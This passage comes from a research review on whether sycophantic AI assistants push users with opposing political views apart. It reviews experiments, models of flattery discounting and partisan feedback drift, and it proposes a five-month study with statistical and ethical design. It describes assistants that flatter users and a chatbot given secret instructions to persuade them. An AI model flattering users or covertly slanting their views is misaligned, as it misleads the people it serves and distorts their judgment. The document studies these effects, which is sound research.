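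People were more confident after the chats, which could be a sign of reinforcement, but they were not significantly more confident in the side they had first leaned toward. Much of the new confidence was therefore probably in revised choices.

### Whether companies will make assistants more sycophantic

If extra sycophancy removes the convergence, even more of it might cause divergence. To see whether the market is heading that way, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's standard assistant, all were less sycophantic than the experiment's more sycophantic one, and there has been no upward trend since 2024. These were first replies to strangers, and an assistant that remembers its user may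 agree more, as the study of students' chat histories found for several models.

Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic assistant either. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant.

This seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that more than half of participants preferred a sycophantic assistant to a neutral or a challenging one. However, those participants were discussing personal problems, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic assistant with an even more sycophantic one, for decisions about things like savings. People may like agreement up to a point, and want less of it when money is at stake.

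### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a model in which users know that assistants flatter them and correct for it. The assistant has an honest estimate s of the best choice, but adds an amount b in the direction the user is leaning. Its message is

m = s + b·d

where d is +1 for a user leaning up and −1 for a user leaning down. The user expects flattery of size e, subtracts it, and averages the result with their own estimate:

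new estimate = (1 − w)·old estimate + w·(m − e·d)

The weight w is higher when the user considers the assistant better informed. If the two users start a distance G apart, advice changes the distance by

w·[2(b − e) − G]

For example, Ana plans to put $700 of her $1,000 in the stock fund and Bruno plans to put in $300. The assistant's honest estimate is $500, but it suggests $600 to Ana and $400 to Bruno. If both expect $100 of flattery, they work out that the honest estimate is $500, so the flattery has no effect. If each then gives that estimate a weight of 25%, Ana moves to $650 and Bruno to $350, and the distance between them falls from $400 to $300.

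If they expect no flattery, Ana moves to $675 and Bruno to $325. They are still closer together than before, because the assistant's advice was more cautious than Ana's plan and bolder than Bruno's. Naive users diverge only if the assistant's advice is more extreme than their own plans. For instance, if it told Ana to invest $750 and Bruno $250, they would end up $425 apart.

So the convergence doesn't prove that people discount flattery, because users who take the assistant's answers at face value would also converge if the assistant were more moderate than they are. GPT's answers on abortion were more moderate than the users' views, and the Financial Times analysis assumed the same kind of averaging, with no correction for flattery.

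The evidence that people discount flattery is indirect. Participants who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less often, which fits the model if people learn from experience what to expect. But frequent users also found the chats more useful, so they may instead have given the advice more weight, which would also increase convergence. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased, which suggests that they didn't discount the flattery.

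The model also shows why other theories predict the opposite. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the user is deciding whether vaccines are safe, and each agreeable report pushes the user further toward one of two answers. In this model, the user is deciding how much to invest, so an agreeable answer can still be lower than the user's own figure. If the assistant suggests exactly $700 to a naive Ana, her plan doesn't change, although she becomes surer of it. Political questions can be of either kind. An assistant can give an agreeable but more moderate answer to "How many immigrants should the country admit?" but has much less room to do so with "Is the other party dangerous?"

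### Political identity

Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views on matters tied to their identity. A few of the decisions in their study touched on politics, such as how much a carbon offset is worth, but none required siding with a party. Most participants had formed their leaning only a minute or so before the chat. Unlike an opinion about a stock fund, a person's 30-year opposition to abortion is tied to their friends, their vote and perhaps their church.

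The political evidence is less reassuring, because Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbot made people's views on gun control more extreme. If that happened to both supporters and opponents, the two sides moved apart. Standard GPT-4o had no such effect, so the experiment shows neither that ordinary assistants cause divergence nor the convergence seen in the 30 decisions.

The difference may come from the topic or from the chatbots. Even Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic assistant gave opposing arguments almost a quarter of the time, while the political chatbots that had the clearest effect supplied facts for one side. An experiment would have to use the same assistants for both kinds of question to separate the two explanations.

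In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to using an assistant chosen for its politics. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

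The nearest thing to an echo chamber in this design is the chatbot that shared the participant's party and agreed with them. People found it the most satisfying of the four. Yet after four exchanges, their positions on the issue had not become detectably more extreme than those of people who talked to the other chatbots, including those that disagreed. There was no group without a chatbot, so all four versions might have moved people in the same direction.

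### Months of use

No experiment has followed users with opposite political views through months of conversation with a sycophantic assistant. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues covered personal topics and measured people's relationships, not the gap between users with opposing views.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on long-term use, although its chatbot argued against users instead of agreeing with them. The researchers built an assistant resembling ChatGPT, and 3,160 registered voters used it for everyday purposes for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

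Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against people's views moved attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the secret version's effect.

The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it is relevant to jobs, money and AI, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secret version had seen basic income mentioned. The team then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw the subject mentioned.

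A sycophantic assistant faces the same obstacle, because it can't reinforce an opinion on immigration if the user never mentions immigration. For most people and most political topics, months of use may therefore contain very little political agreement. But the people who do bring up politics probably have the strongest views, and an average over all users would hide what happens to them. A sycophantic assistant also doesn't need to be subtle, because users who enjoy its agreement may raise the subject again, whereas an assistant that kept arguing for basic income would soon annoy people.

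### Dialogues that reduce conspiracy beliefs

Talking with an assistant that disagrees can change even firm beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued against the theory, responding to each person's reasons. In two experiments with 2,193 people in total, average confidence fell by 10.9 and 14.6 points. In the second experiment, it fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to a chatbot about something else. Of those who initially believed the theory, 23% ended up on the disbelieving side of the scale.

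Costello and colleagues then removed possible causes of the effect one at a time:

- Telling people that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference.
- Instructing it to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference either.
- A single message in place of a conversation kept about 79% of the effect.
- Instructing it to persuade without facts or reasoning cut the drop in confidence to 3.8 points.

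Tests of this size could have missed moderate differences, but the contrast with the last version is clear. The effect was somewhat larger among people who trusted AI, though it was also substantial among those who didn't and among people whose friends and family shared the belief. The last result suggests that like-minded company doesn't by itself make people immune to evidence. However, people who join a paid online study may be more open to persuasion than committed believers, and someone in Nguyen's kind of echo chamber might refuse to talk to the chatbot.

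Facts also accounted for the effect in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, so the assistant's selection of facts can affect whether users' views move together or apart. Believers and skeptics should converge if each gets the evidence that best answers their own mistakes, but they may diverge if each gets evidence that supports what they already think, even if all of it is true.

### Agreement from the other side

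Agreement can also reduce hostility if it comes from an unexpected source. Kim and colleagues measured how warmly people felt toward each party on a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracted each person's score for the other party from the score for their own. They call this difference affective polarization, although it describes one person's feelings rather than the spread of opinion in a population.

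An agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced the difference by 5.29 points, or about 11%, compared with an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party. It also reduced the gap people perceived between the parties on the issue by 9.64 points, or about 19%. Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to surprise. For example, a Democrat who opposes tariffs and meets a Republican chatbot that also opposes them learns that some Republicans might agree with her.

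A disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party also reduced the difference in warmth, by 3.12 points, but mainly because people came to like their own party less rather than the other party more. When the team surveyed people again at least a month later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had people question a chatbot that represented a typical member of the other party. In one of their five studies, Democrats rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth after talking to a Republican chatbot about environmental policy, compared with 17 after a chat about cats and dogs. In a later study, most of the gain faded within a week. The chatbots expressed more extreme views than the partisans they represented, but the Republican chatbot's views were still closer to those of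 real Republicans than Democrats' guesses were.

Lira Luttges and colleagues asked participants to choose between talking with a real member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes. Of those who had first talked about immigration with a chatbot from the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the control group. A chatbot can therefore make people slightly more willing to talk to opponents, which would weaken homophily.

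These studies don't show what ordinary sycophancy does. ChatGPT doesn't normally present itself as a Republican, so a Democrat learns nothing about Republicans when it agrees with them. Users would also have to seek out a chatbot from the other party, and Kim and colleagues' participants were less satisfied when that kind of chatbot agreed with them than when one from their own party did.

### Assistants that learn from separate audiences

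Users with opposite views might also move apart more slowly, through changes in the assistants. If Democrats and Republicans prefer different assistants, and each company trains its assistant on its own users' feedback, the assistants could drift apart politically. This would give users another reason to choose their assistant by party. Törnberg and colleagues call this the centrifugal alignment spiral.

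The test of the training step used pairs of identical copies of three small open models. Simulated users chose between answers to 500 survey questions, and each user preferred the answer most popular in their party. In each pair, one copy learned from the choices of a 90% Democratic audience and the other from those of a 90% Republican audience. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes a model more likely to give answers that users preferred and less likely to give ones they rejected.

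The team then asked each pair 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 40.9% of them differently, compared with 20.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all five training runs for each model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. For Qwen, this difference persisted on subjects that the team had left out of training, such as foreign policy. It persisted less consistently for the other two models.

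These percentages are weak evidence about how far commercial assistants will drift. Real audiences are much less divided than 90 to 10, and the test used the questions that divide the parties most. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral disagreed on less than 4% of the questions. Two copies trained on the same audience would also disagree on some questions by chance, so the consistent political direction is better evidence than the percentages.

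### When small differences grow

Törnberg and colleagues used a simulation to study what happens when sorting and training repeat. It has 5,000 users and four assistants, all with positions between −1 (left) and +1 (right). Users cluster around −0.4 and +0.4, while the assistants start close to the center. In each round, user i gives assistant m a score:

Uᵢₘ(t) = −α·|xᵢ − zₘ(t)| + ρ·(1 if the user chose m last time, otherwise 0)

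Here xᵢ is the user's position, zₘ is the assistant's, α is how much users care about political fit, and ρ is the pull of habit. The probability of choosing an assistant rises with its score:

Pᵢₘ(t) = exp(Uᵢₘ(t)) / Σₖ exp(Uᵢₖ(t))

Each user's feedback is their own position plus some random noise. The assistant then moves toward the average feedback from its audience, f̄ₘ:

zₘ(t+1) = zₘ(t) + η·[f̄ₘ(t) − zₘ(t)] − λ·zₘ(t)

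The parameter η is how strongly the assistant responds to feedback, and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back toward the center. For example, suppose an assistant is at +0.10, its audience averages +0.20, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. Feedback moves the assistant right by 0.005 and the developer pulls it back by 0.001, so it ends the round at +0.104.

With these values of η and λ, an assistant drifts outward only if its audience's average position is at least 1.2 times as far from the center as its own. That ratio depends on α. While the assistants are still near the center and habit has no effect, the equations imply that an assistant at +0.10 attracts an audience averaging about +0.16 if α is 4, which is enough to pull it outward. If α is 2, the audience averages about +0.08, and the assistant moves back toward the center. The threshold is an α of roughly 2.9.

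Törnberg and colleagues estimated α from the partisan gaps in the human model-choice experiment. They got 1.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0, depending on which of two tasks they used and how different they assumed the assistants seemed to users. Only the highest estimate is above the tipping point, and the main simulation uses that value. In the simulation, small initial differences grow and each assistant's audience becomes more partisan. This could happen, but it requires users who care a lot about small political differences. When α is close to the tipping point, habit can be enough to start the process, because users who stay with an assistant keep giving it the same kind of feedback.

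In the simulation, the assistants move apart but each user's position stays fixed, so the two camps of users are as far apart at the end as at the beginning. Each camp increasingly gets its answers from assistants that share its views. Since the population was polarized from the start, that would still create an echo chamber in Cinelli and colleagues' sense. For users to diverge, the assistants' answers would also have to change their opinions, which the simulation leaves out. No one has tested whether people would notice the differences that this training produces and choose assistants accordingly.

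A single assistant could also mirror users on both sides, so they would have less reason to split between different assistants. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback labeled with each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3 to 4%.

In the simulation, pooling feedback, so that every assistant learned from the average feedback of all users, stopped the assistants from drifting apart, even though people still chose assistants by political fit. Törnberg and colleagues also tested pooling on a smaller version of Qwen, with one training run for each mix of feedback. When each of two copies learned only from its own audience, they disagreed on 31.9% of new questions. This fell to 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the general population, and to 3.8% when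 all of it did.

A company with users from both parties could do this alone by balancing the feedback it trains on. If one company's users are mostly Democrats and another's are mostly Republicans, the two would need a common set of feedback. They would have to decide whose preferences that feedback should represent, and they have commercial reasons not to share their data.

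## A study that could detect an echo chamber

The proposed study would follow people with opposing political views for five months to see how an assistant that agrees with them affects their opinions on four divisive topics: gun control, immigration, taxes and policing. It would combine methods that researchers have already tried separately.

### Five groups

The closest model for the proposed study is Velez and colleagues' experiment on universal basic income. Participants could bring a summary of their preferences from the assistant they already used, which made switching easier. During the four weeks before random assignment, their average trust in the new assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The proposed study would also begin with four weeks of ordinary use, then randomly assign people to one of five groups for 16 weeks.

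| Group | What its members use |
|---|---|
| No assistant | No AI assistant of any kind |
| Fixed view | An assistant that takes the same positions with everyone: liberal on all four topics for a random half of the group, conservative for the rest |
| Partial mirror | An assistant that takes the user's side in a random half of its replies and gives both sides equal space in the others |
| Full mirror | An assistant that takes the user's side in every reply |
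| Choice | Whichever assistant they pick after trying the liberal, conservative and full-mirror versions, with a chance to switch each month |

The assistants should differ only in whose side they take, so they need the same underlying model, tone and length of reply. Instructions alone may not achieve this, since Ibrahim and colleagues had to pass their neutral assistant's replies through a second model call to remove leftover validation. The mirrors would follow the user's latest stated opinion, so they would keep agreeing with someone who changed their mind. All versions would make only true statements. A mirror would agree by choosing facts that support the user's opinion, since one-sided facts seemed to affect political opinions more than praise did.

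Participants would have to discuss one of the topics at least twice a week, because otherwise many would never mention politics, as happened with basic income. The study would therefore show what happens to people who discuss politics with an assistant, and surveys would have to measure how many people do.

Researchers can realistically ask people to give up AI assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) did this with regular ChatGPT users. But if abstaining leads people to socialize more, as the title reports, the no-assistant group will also hear more opinions from other people. Comparing that group with the full-mirror group therefore measures the total effect of having a full-mirror assistant, including the effect of any conversations it replaces. Comparing the full-mirror group with the groups given fixed-view assistants comes closer to isolating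 the effect of mirroring.

### Opinions and other sources

The study should measure users' opinions with surveys outside the chat, because what people type depends partly on what the assistant has just written. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the arguments a chatbot raised likewise depended on what participants had typed, so Conlon and Schwardmann also scored its replies to 60 fixed opening messages.

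The surveys would ask about position and certainty separately. Each position scale needs some questions about extreme proposals, such as banning all private guns, so that few people start at the end of the scale with no room to become more extreme. Participants would answer at the start, every month, and again a month after the study ends. The last survey is needed because effects fade. In a preliminary test on Velez and colleagues' platform, a chatbot that presented social media favorably moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

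The researchers would also need to know what people hear from sources other than the assistant. The participants who gave up AI completed 11 daily surveys about how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socializing. For one week each month, participants in the proposed study would complete similar surveys, reporting every conversation, article, video and post they encountered on the four topics and whether each supported their view. The platform would record the assistant's replies automatically.

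Suppose that in one week a participant receives six replies about gun control from a full mirror, has four conversations about it with other people, and reads ten articles and posts. The assistant supplies 6 of the 20 opinions, or 30%. If 8 of the other 14 agree with the participant, the assistant raises the share of agreeing opinions from 57% to 70%. This count gives a one-line reply the same weight as an hour-long argument, so the study should also calculate the shares by time spent.

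### One estimate for each part

| Part | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of liberals who choose the liberal assistant, minus the share of conservatives who do | First choice in the choice group |
| Mirroring | Difference between replies to the same question for supporters and opponents, divided by the difference between their own opinions | Rerunning each assistant with different users' histories |
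| Influence | Difference in final opinion between people assigned the liberal and the conservative assistant | Fixed-view group |
| Divergence | Change in the gap between supporters and opponents, compared with having no assistant | Full-mirror and no-assistant groups |
| Assistant's share | Its replies as a share of all opinions received on a topic | Platform records and daily surveys |

**Selection.** If 45% of liberals and 15% of conservatives choose the liberal assistant, the estimated selection effect is 30 percentage points. The share who choose the mirror shows how many prefer an assistant that agrees with them on everything to one that consistently takes their political side. Participants with mixed views, such as a conservative who favors gun control, are the most informative for this comparison.

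Participants in all five groups should also say, at the start and end of the study, which assistant they would choose and whether they would rather talk to a person. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked a similar question about personal problems before and after 28 days of daily chatbot use, and found that this use shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. The assistant a participant is randomly assigned could therefore affect what they choose later.

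The mirroring score is 0 for an assistant with fixed views and 1 for a full mirror. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, which studied students' chat histories, used the same basic method of generating replies with and without a user's history. Researchers could also score commercial products to see which experimental assistant each most resembles. In Timoneda's audit, for example, GPT-5.5's average answers on abortion differed by 3.58 points between users who were 10 points apart. That gives a score of 0.36, between the fixed-view assistant and the partial mirror.

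**Influence.** The study randomly assigns users a liberal or a conservative assistant, so selection can't explain a later difference between the two groups. The partial mirror allows a second check because it takes the user's side in randomly chosen replies. Comparing the opinions users express after each kind of reply would show short-term effects, although the surveys are better evidence of lasting ones.

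**Divergence.** Conlon and Schwardmann's equation needs only one addition, each person's starting opinion:

final opinion = a + c·start + b₀·Up + b₁·Mirror·Up + b₂·Mirror·Down + error

Up now marks people who start on the supporting side of a topic, and Down marks those who start on the opposing side. Mirror is 1 for the full-mirror group and 0 for the no-assistant group. As before, the gap grows by b₁ − b₂. If b₁ is +0.06 and b₂ is −0.04, the gap grows by 0.10 standard deviations.

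Researchers can see what happens when people pick their own assistant by running the equation with the choice group in place of the full-mirror group. They would calculate opinion coherence and mutual information from the platform records and daily surveys, using replies swapped between users as the baseline. These two measures would describe how like-minded each group's contacts are, while the random assignment would show how the assistants affected people's opinions.

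### Why small samples inflate mutual information

Chance alone makes some opinions and replies coincide, and mutual information counts every coincidence as a relationship. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the approximate size of the error:

bias ≈ (r − 1)(c − 1) / 2N

Here r is the number of categories for the user's opinion, c is the number for the reply, and N is the number of observations. With three categories each (for, neutral and against) and 40 observations, the bias is 4/80, or 0.05 nats. An assistant whose replies were unrelated to its users' opinions would therefore score about 0.05 on average. Bâ gives an example from car insurance in which drivers' ages and the severity of their claims share only 0.0097 nats. With 100 drivers, the bias is 0.03, about three times the true value.

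This could easily produce a false trend. If users have 400 exchanges on a topic in the first month and 40 in the fifth, the bias grows from 0.005 to 0.05, and the assistant appears to mirror them more over time. For this reason, Balsamo and colleagues chose not to compare weeks.

Calculating mutual information for each user and averaging the results doesn't help either. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, note that averaging reduces random error but not bias. With 40 exchanges from each of a thousand users, the average would still be about 0.05 too high. Pooling one exchange from each user reduces the bias to 0.002.

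The influence measure, which is how much a reply helps predict the user's next opinion once we know the previous one, has a larger bias because it divides the data into more categories. With three categories for each variable, the same reasoning gives a bias of 12/(2N), or 0.15 nats for 40 observations. That is more than the 0.086 nats in the earlier two-sided example, where an opposing reply changed the minds of a quarter of its readers.

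There are two common remedies:

- **Correction.** Subtract (r − 1)(c − 1)/2N from the result. Bâ recommends this for samples of up to 200 and finds that it makes little difference from about 500.
- **Permutation.** Shuffle the replies among users many times, calculate mutual information each time, and subtract the average. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* describes this method for recordings of brain cells, with 500 shuffles per cell.

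Both remedies can subtract too much when mirroring is strong. Lorenz and colleagues found that the bias shrinks as the true information rises, because fewer combinations of values occur. An assistant that always mirrors the user produces only three of the nine possible combinations of opinion and reply. With 40 observations, its uncorrected score is about 0.025 nats too low, and subtracting 0.05 nats triples the error. The remedies are therefore most useful for assistants that mirror weakly or not at all.

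To test whether there is any relationship, researchers can multiply the uncorrected mutual information by 2N and compare the result with a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. With three categories per variable and 40 observations, the uncorrected value must exceed 0.119 nats to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold for the corrected value is 0.069 nats, because the correction subtracts 0.05.

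### Many messages from the same person

Bâ's formula assumes independent observations, but someone who opposes gun control on Monday will probably still oppose it on Thursday. If each person contributes m of the N observations, a standard formula for averages gives an effective sample size of N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between observations from the same person. If ρ is 0.5, ten exchanges from each of four users provide about as much information as one exchange from each of seven users.

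The study should swap one user's whole set of replies on a topic with another's, because shuffling single replies between users would ignore this dependence and make chance results look significant. Its other estimates should also calculate uncertainty by person, not by message.

### Errors in scoring replies

The platform would record hundreds of thousands of replies, so a language model would have to score most of them. Agreement between models is not enough to establish that their scores are accurate. In Timoneda's audit, two AI judges' scores had a correlation of 0.92 with each other but only 0.74 with a human coder's. On a scale from 0 to 10, the human and AI scores were within one point of each other for 78% of answers.

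Even random scoring mistakes greatly reduce the measured mutual information. For a full mirror with two equal camps, a scorer that misreads one reply in ten lowers it from 0.693 to 0.368 nats, while coherence falls only from 1 to 0.91. Systematic mistakes can make an assistant appear to mirror users when it doesn't. If the scorer treats "I understand why you feel that way" as agreement, a polite, neutral assistant will seem to take everyone's side.

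To correct for errors in the AI scores, researchers can have people score a random sample of replies without knowing which group each came from. If the AI scores give a mirroring estimate of 0.50 but overstate mirroring by 0.08 in the human-scored sample, the corrected estimate is 0.42. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for such corrections, including ppi_py for Python and dsl for R.

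*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that *design-based supervised learning*, the method behind the dsl package, works no matter how biased the AI scores are. The method requires only that every reply had a known, nonzero chance of being chosen for human scoring. The same paper warns that such corrections reduce false positives but don't specifically guard against missing a real effect. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) recommends keeping the AI's probability for each category, not just its top choice, to get more from the same human scores.

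Refusals need their own category, which raises the bias for 40 observations from 0.05 to 0.075 nats. They also affect the mirroring estimate if the assistant answers one side more often. Suppose it answers 95% of supporters' questions and 60% of opponents'. A method called Lee bounds corrects for this excess by estimating mirroring twice, once without the most favorable 37% or so of the answers to supporters and once without the least favorable 37%. If both estimates are above zero, unequal refusals probably don't explain the mirroring. In Timoneda's audit, both were above zero for every system that took positions, except Claude on abortion and Grok on Catalan independence.

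### People who leave

Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 3,160 people, and 2,566 completed the final survey, a loss of 19%. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, 15.7% of people with an assistant did not complete all 12 sessions, while 10% of the no-assistant group missed a survey. Losses of this size can create a false effect or hide a real one if different kinds of people leave different groups.

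For example, suppose half of gun control's supporters score 60 out of 100 and half score 80, while half of its opponents score 40 and half score 20. The two sides average 70 and 30, so the gap is 40 points. If a fifth of the people at 80 and at 20 quit because the assistant irritates them, the gap among those who remain is 37.8 points. The gap has shrunk by 0.1 standard deviations, even though only 10% of the group has left and nobody has changed their mind.

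Including starting opinions in the equation fixes the problem in this example, but not when people leave because their opinions are changing. For instance, users of a mirror might become more extreme and lose patience with surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues used a statistical method that assumes the recorded data explain who is missing, which would be false in this case. The study should therefore keep paying people to answer surveys after they stop chatting, and analyze everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. It should also report how much the result would change under pessimistic assumptions about people who drop out.

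### How many people the study needs

A change of 0.1 standard deviations in the gap is a reasonable target. It is about half the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found after a three-minute chat. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 8(1 − ρ²) · (2.8 / 0.1)²

Here ρ is the correlation between starting and final opinions, and half of each group starts on each side. The 8 comes from comparing four averages, each based on half a group. The better the starting opinions predict the final ones, the less random variation remains.

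| Assumption | People who must finish, per group |
|---|---|
| Starting opinions predict nothing | 6,300 |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 2,300 |
| Starting opinions predict as well as Velez and colleagues' results imply | 1,300 |
| The same, but only 60% of people discuss the topic | 3,600 |

The third row is based on the precision of the basic income experiment. Its estimate of the average shift had a standard error, or typical random error, of 0.018 standard deviations. If both sides move outward equally, the gap changes by twice the average shift, so the standard error of that change would be 0.036. An effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to be detected 80% of the time, so the smallest change in the gap that the study could detect that often is about 0.1. The last row shows why participants should be required to discuss the topics. Otherwise, the 40% who never do would dilute an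 effect of 0.1 to 0.06.

With 2,300 people per group and 20% drop-out, the study would have to recruit about 14,400 people, more than four times as many as Velez and colleagues assigned. Without the partial-mirror and choice groups it would need about 8,600, but it could not measure selection or the effect of moderate mirroring. Averaging over the four topics would also reduce the number of people needed. Conlon and Schwardmann achieved a standard error of 0.035 with only 1,510 people, partly because each person made ten decisions.

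Influence is easier to detect than divergence. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two averages takes a quarter as many people per group as detecting a change of 0.1 in a gap. A study large enough to detect divergence can therefore detect smaller effects of the fixed-view assistants.

### What existing chat records could supply

Existing records are cheaper than a new experiment, and they show how people behave when they aren't being paid to take part in a study. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) makes this case for chat logs, but notes that they aren't designed to show cause and effect and that companies own much of the data.

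Public collections of chats are best suited to measuring mirroring, because researchers can take real political questions from them and put those questions to current assistants with different user histories. But most collections contain little from any one person. WildChat, which is widely used, averages only 2.5 turns per user, according to the study of students' chat histories. That is too few to show change over months, and there are no surveys to show what the users believed.

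Donated chats can cover longer periods, and researchers can survey the donors, but it is hard to find enough donors who resemble other users. Even the student study, which asked people to use a new chatbot rather than donate old chats, got usable data from only 38 of the more than 500 people who completed its screening survey. It invited 80 of them, and 50 consented. Privacy may be less of an obstacle once people have joined, since only six of the 38 deleted any messages, 14 in all.

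Company logs cover long histories and, if the company keeps them, include the notes an assistant had saved when it wrote each reply. A company could use these logs to measure how strongly its assistant mirrors people, whether mirroring increases with use, and whether people return more often to a version that agrees with them. Companies also test new versions on random groups of users. If two versions differed in sycophancy, a company could survey both groups and estimate influence and divergence with far more people than a university could recruit.

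Without those surveys, the logs contain only the opinions users choose to type. They also omit what people hear elsewhere, so a company can't tell whether its assistant supplies 5% or 60% of the opinions someone receives on immigration. Selection is hard to measure too, because a company rarely knows which other assistants its users considered.

### Ethical limits

Some participants would spend 16 weeks with an assistant designed to agree with them, which the researchers expect might do harm. The 19 people in the delusional-spiral study show how badly long conversations with an agreeable chatbot can go, even if such cases are rare. The experiment should exclude people with a history of psychosis or mania, and an independent board should review conversations and stop the experiment if users deteriorate. The assistant should mirror users only on the four political topics. If someone asks about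 medication, debt or suicide, every version should respond as a careful ordinary assistant would. Vaccines make a poor topic because a participant who became more opposed to them could get sick.

Consent is harder to handle. Review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed Velez and colleagues' secret persuasion exempt from full review. An assistant that secretly mirrored users' views would make the study more realistic, but people can't properly consent to months of slanted information they don't know about. In the proposed study, researchers would tell everyone beforehand that some assistants favor one side or tend to agree with users, but not which assistant each person had. At the end, they would tell participants which one they had and give them the strongest arguments they hadn't heard.

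This warning might lead people to discount the agreement, so the study could underestimate the effect on users who suspect nothing. The underestimate may be small, since Costello and colleagues found no detectable difference when they told people that a chatbot would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Researchers could check by giving a random half of each group a more detailed warning.

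The daily surveys also collect information about people who never agreed to take part, so participants should report whether "a friend" or "a relative" agreed with them without giving names or quotations. The study should finish well before a national election, since a few thousand people would be using assistants designed to favor one side.

### Names for the possible results

The table compares users of a mirroring or chosen assistant with the no-assistant group. For a shared drift, it instead compares users of a fixed-view assistant with the no-assistant group.

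| Name | Selection or mirroring | Certainty | Positions | What users hear overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo chamber | Either or both | Usually higher | Supporters and opponents end up farther apart | Mostly their own view, more than without an assistant |
| Mirroring without effect | Mirroring | Unchanged | Unchanged | More of their own view |
| Private reinforcement without polarization | Either or both | Higher on both sides | Gap unchanged | More of their own view |
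| Shared drift toward the assistant's view | Neither needed | Higher or lower | Both sides move in the same direction | More of the assistant's view |
| Selection alone | Selection | Unchanged | Unchanged | More of their own view |

"Farther apart" means farther than without an assistant, so it includes cases where a mirror merely preserves a gap that would otherwise have narrowed.

"Unchanged" should mean that any change is clearly small. A lack of statistical significance doesn't establish this, because a small study would find no significant change in almost anything. With a standard error of 0.036, the estimated change in the gap would have to be within about 0.03 of zero for the 95% confidence interval to exclude a change of 0.1 in either direction. The researchers should report a result that is neither clearly different from zero nor clearly small as inconclusive, a category missing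 from the table.

The table's standard for an echo chamber is stricter than Cinelli and colleagues' definition, which requires two camps and like-minded contact but doesn't require opinions to change. In a country already divided over gun control, mirroring without effect or selection alone could meet their definition if enough of what people heard came from assistants. The stricter standard distinguishes an assistant that affects the division from one that only reflects it. Results may also differ by topic. The same assistant could drive people apart on guns without changing their opinions on taxes, so the researchers should name the pattern for each topic.
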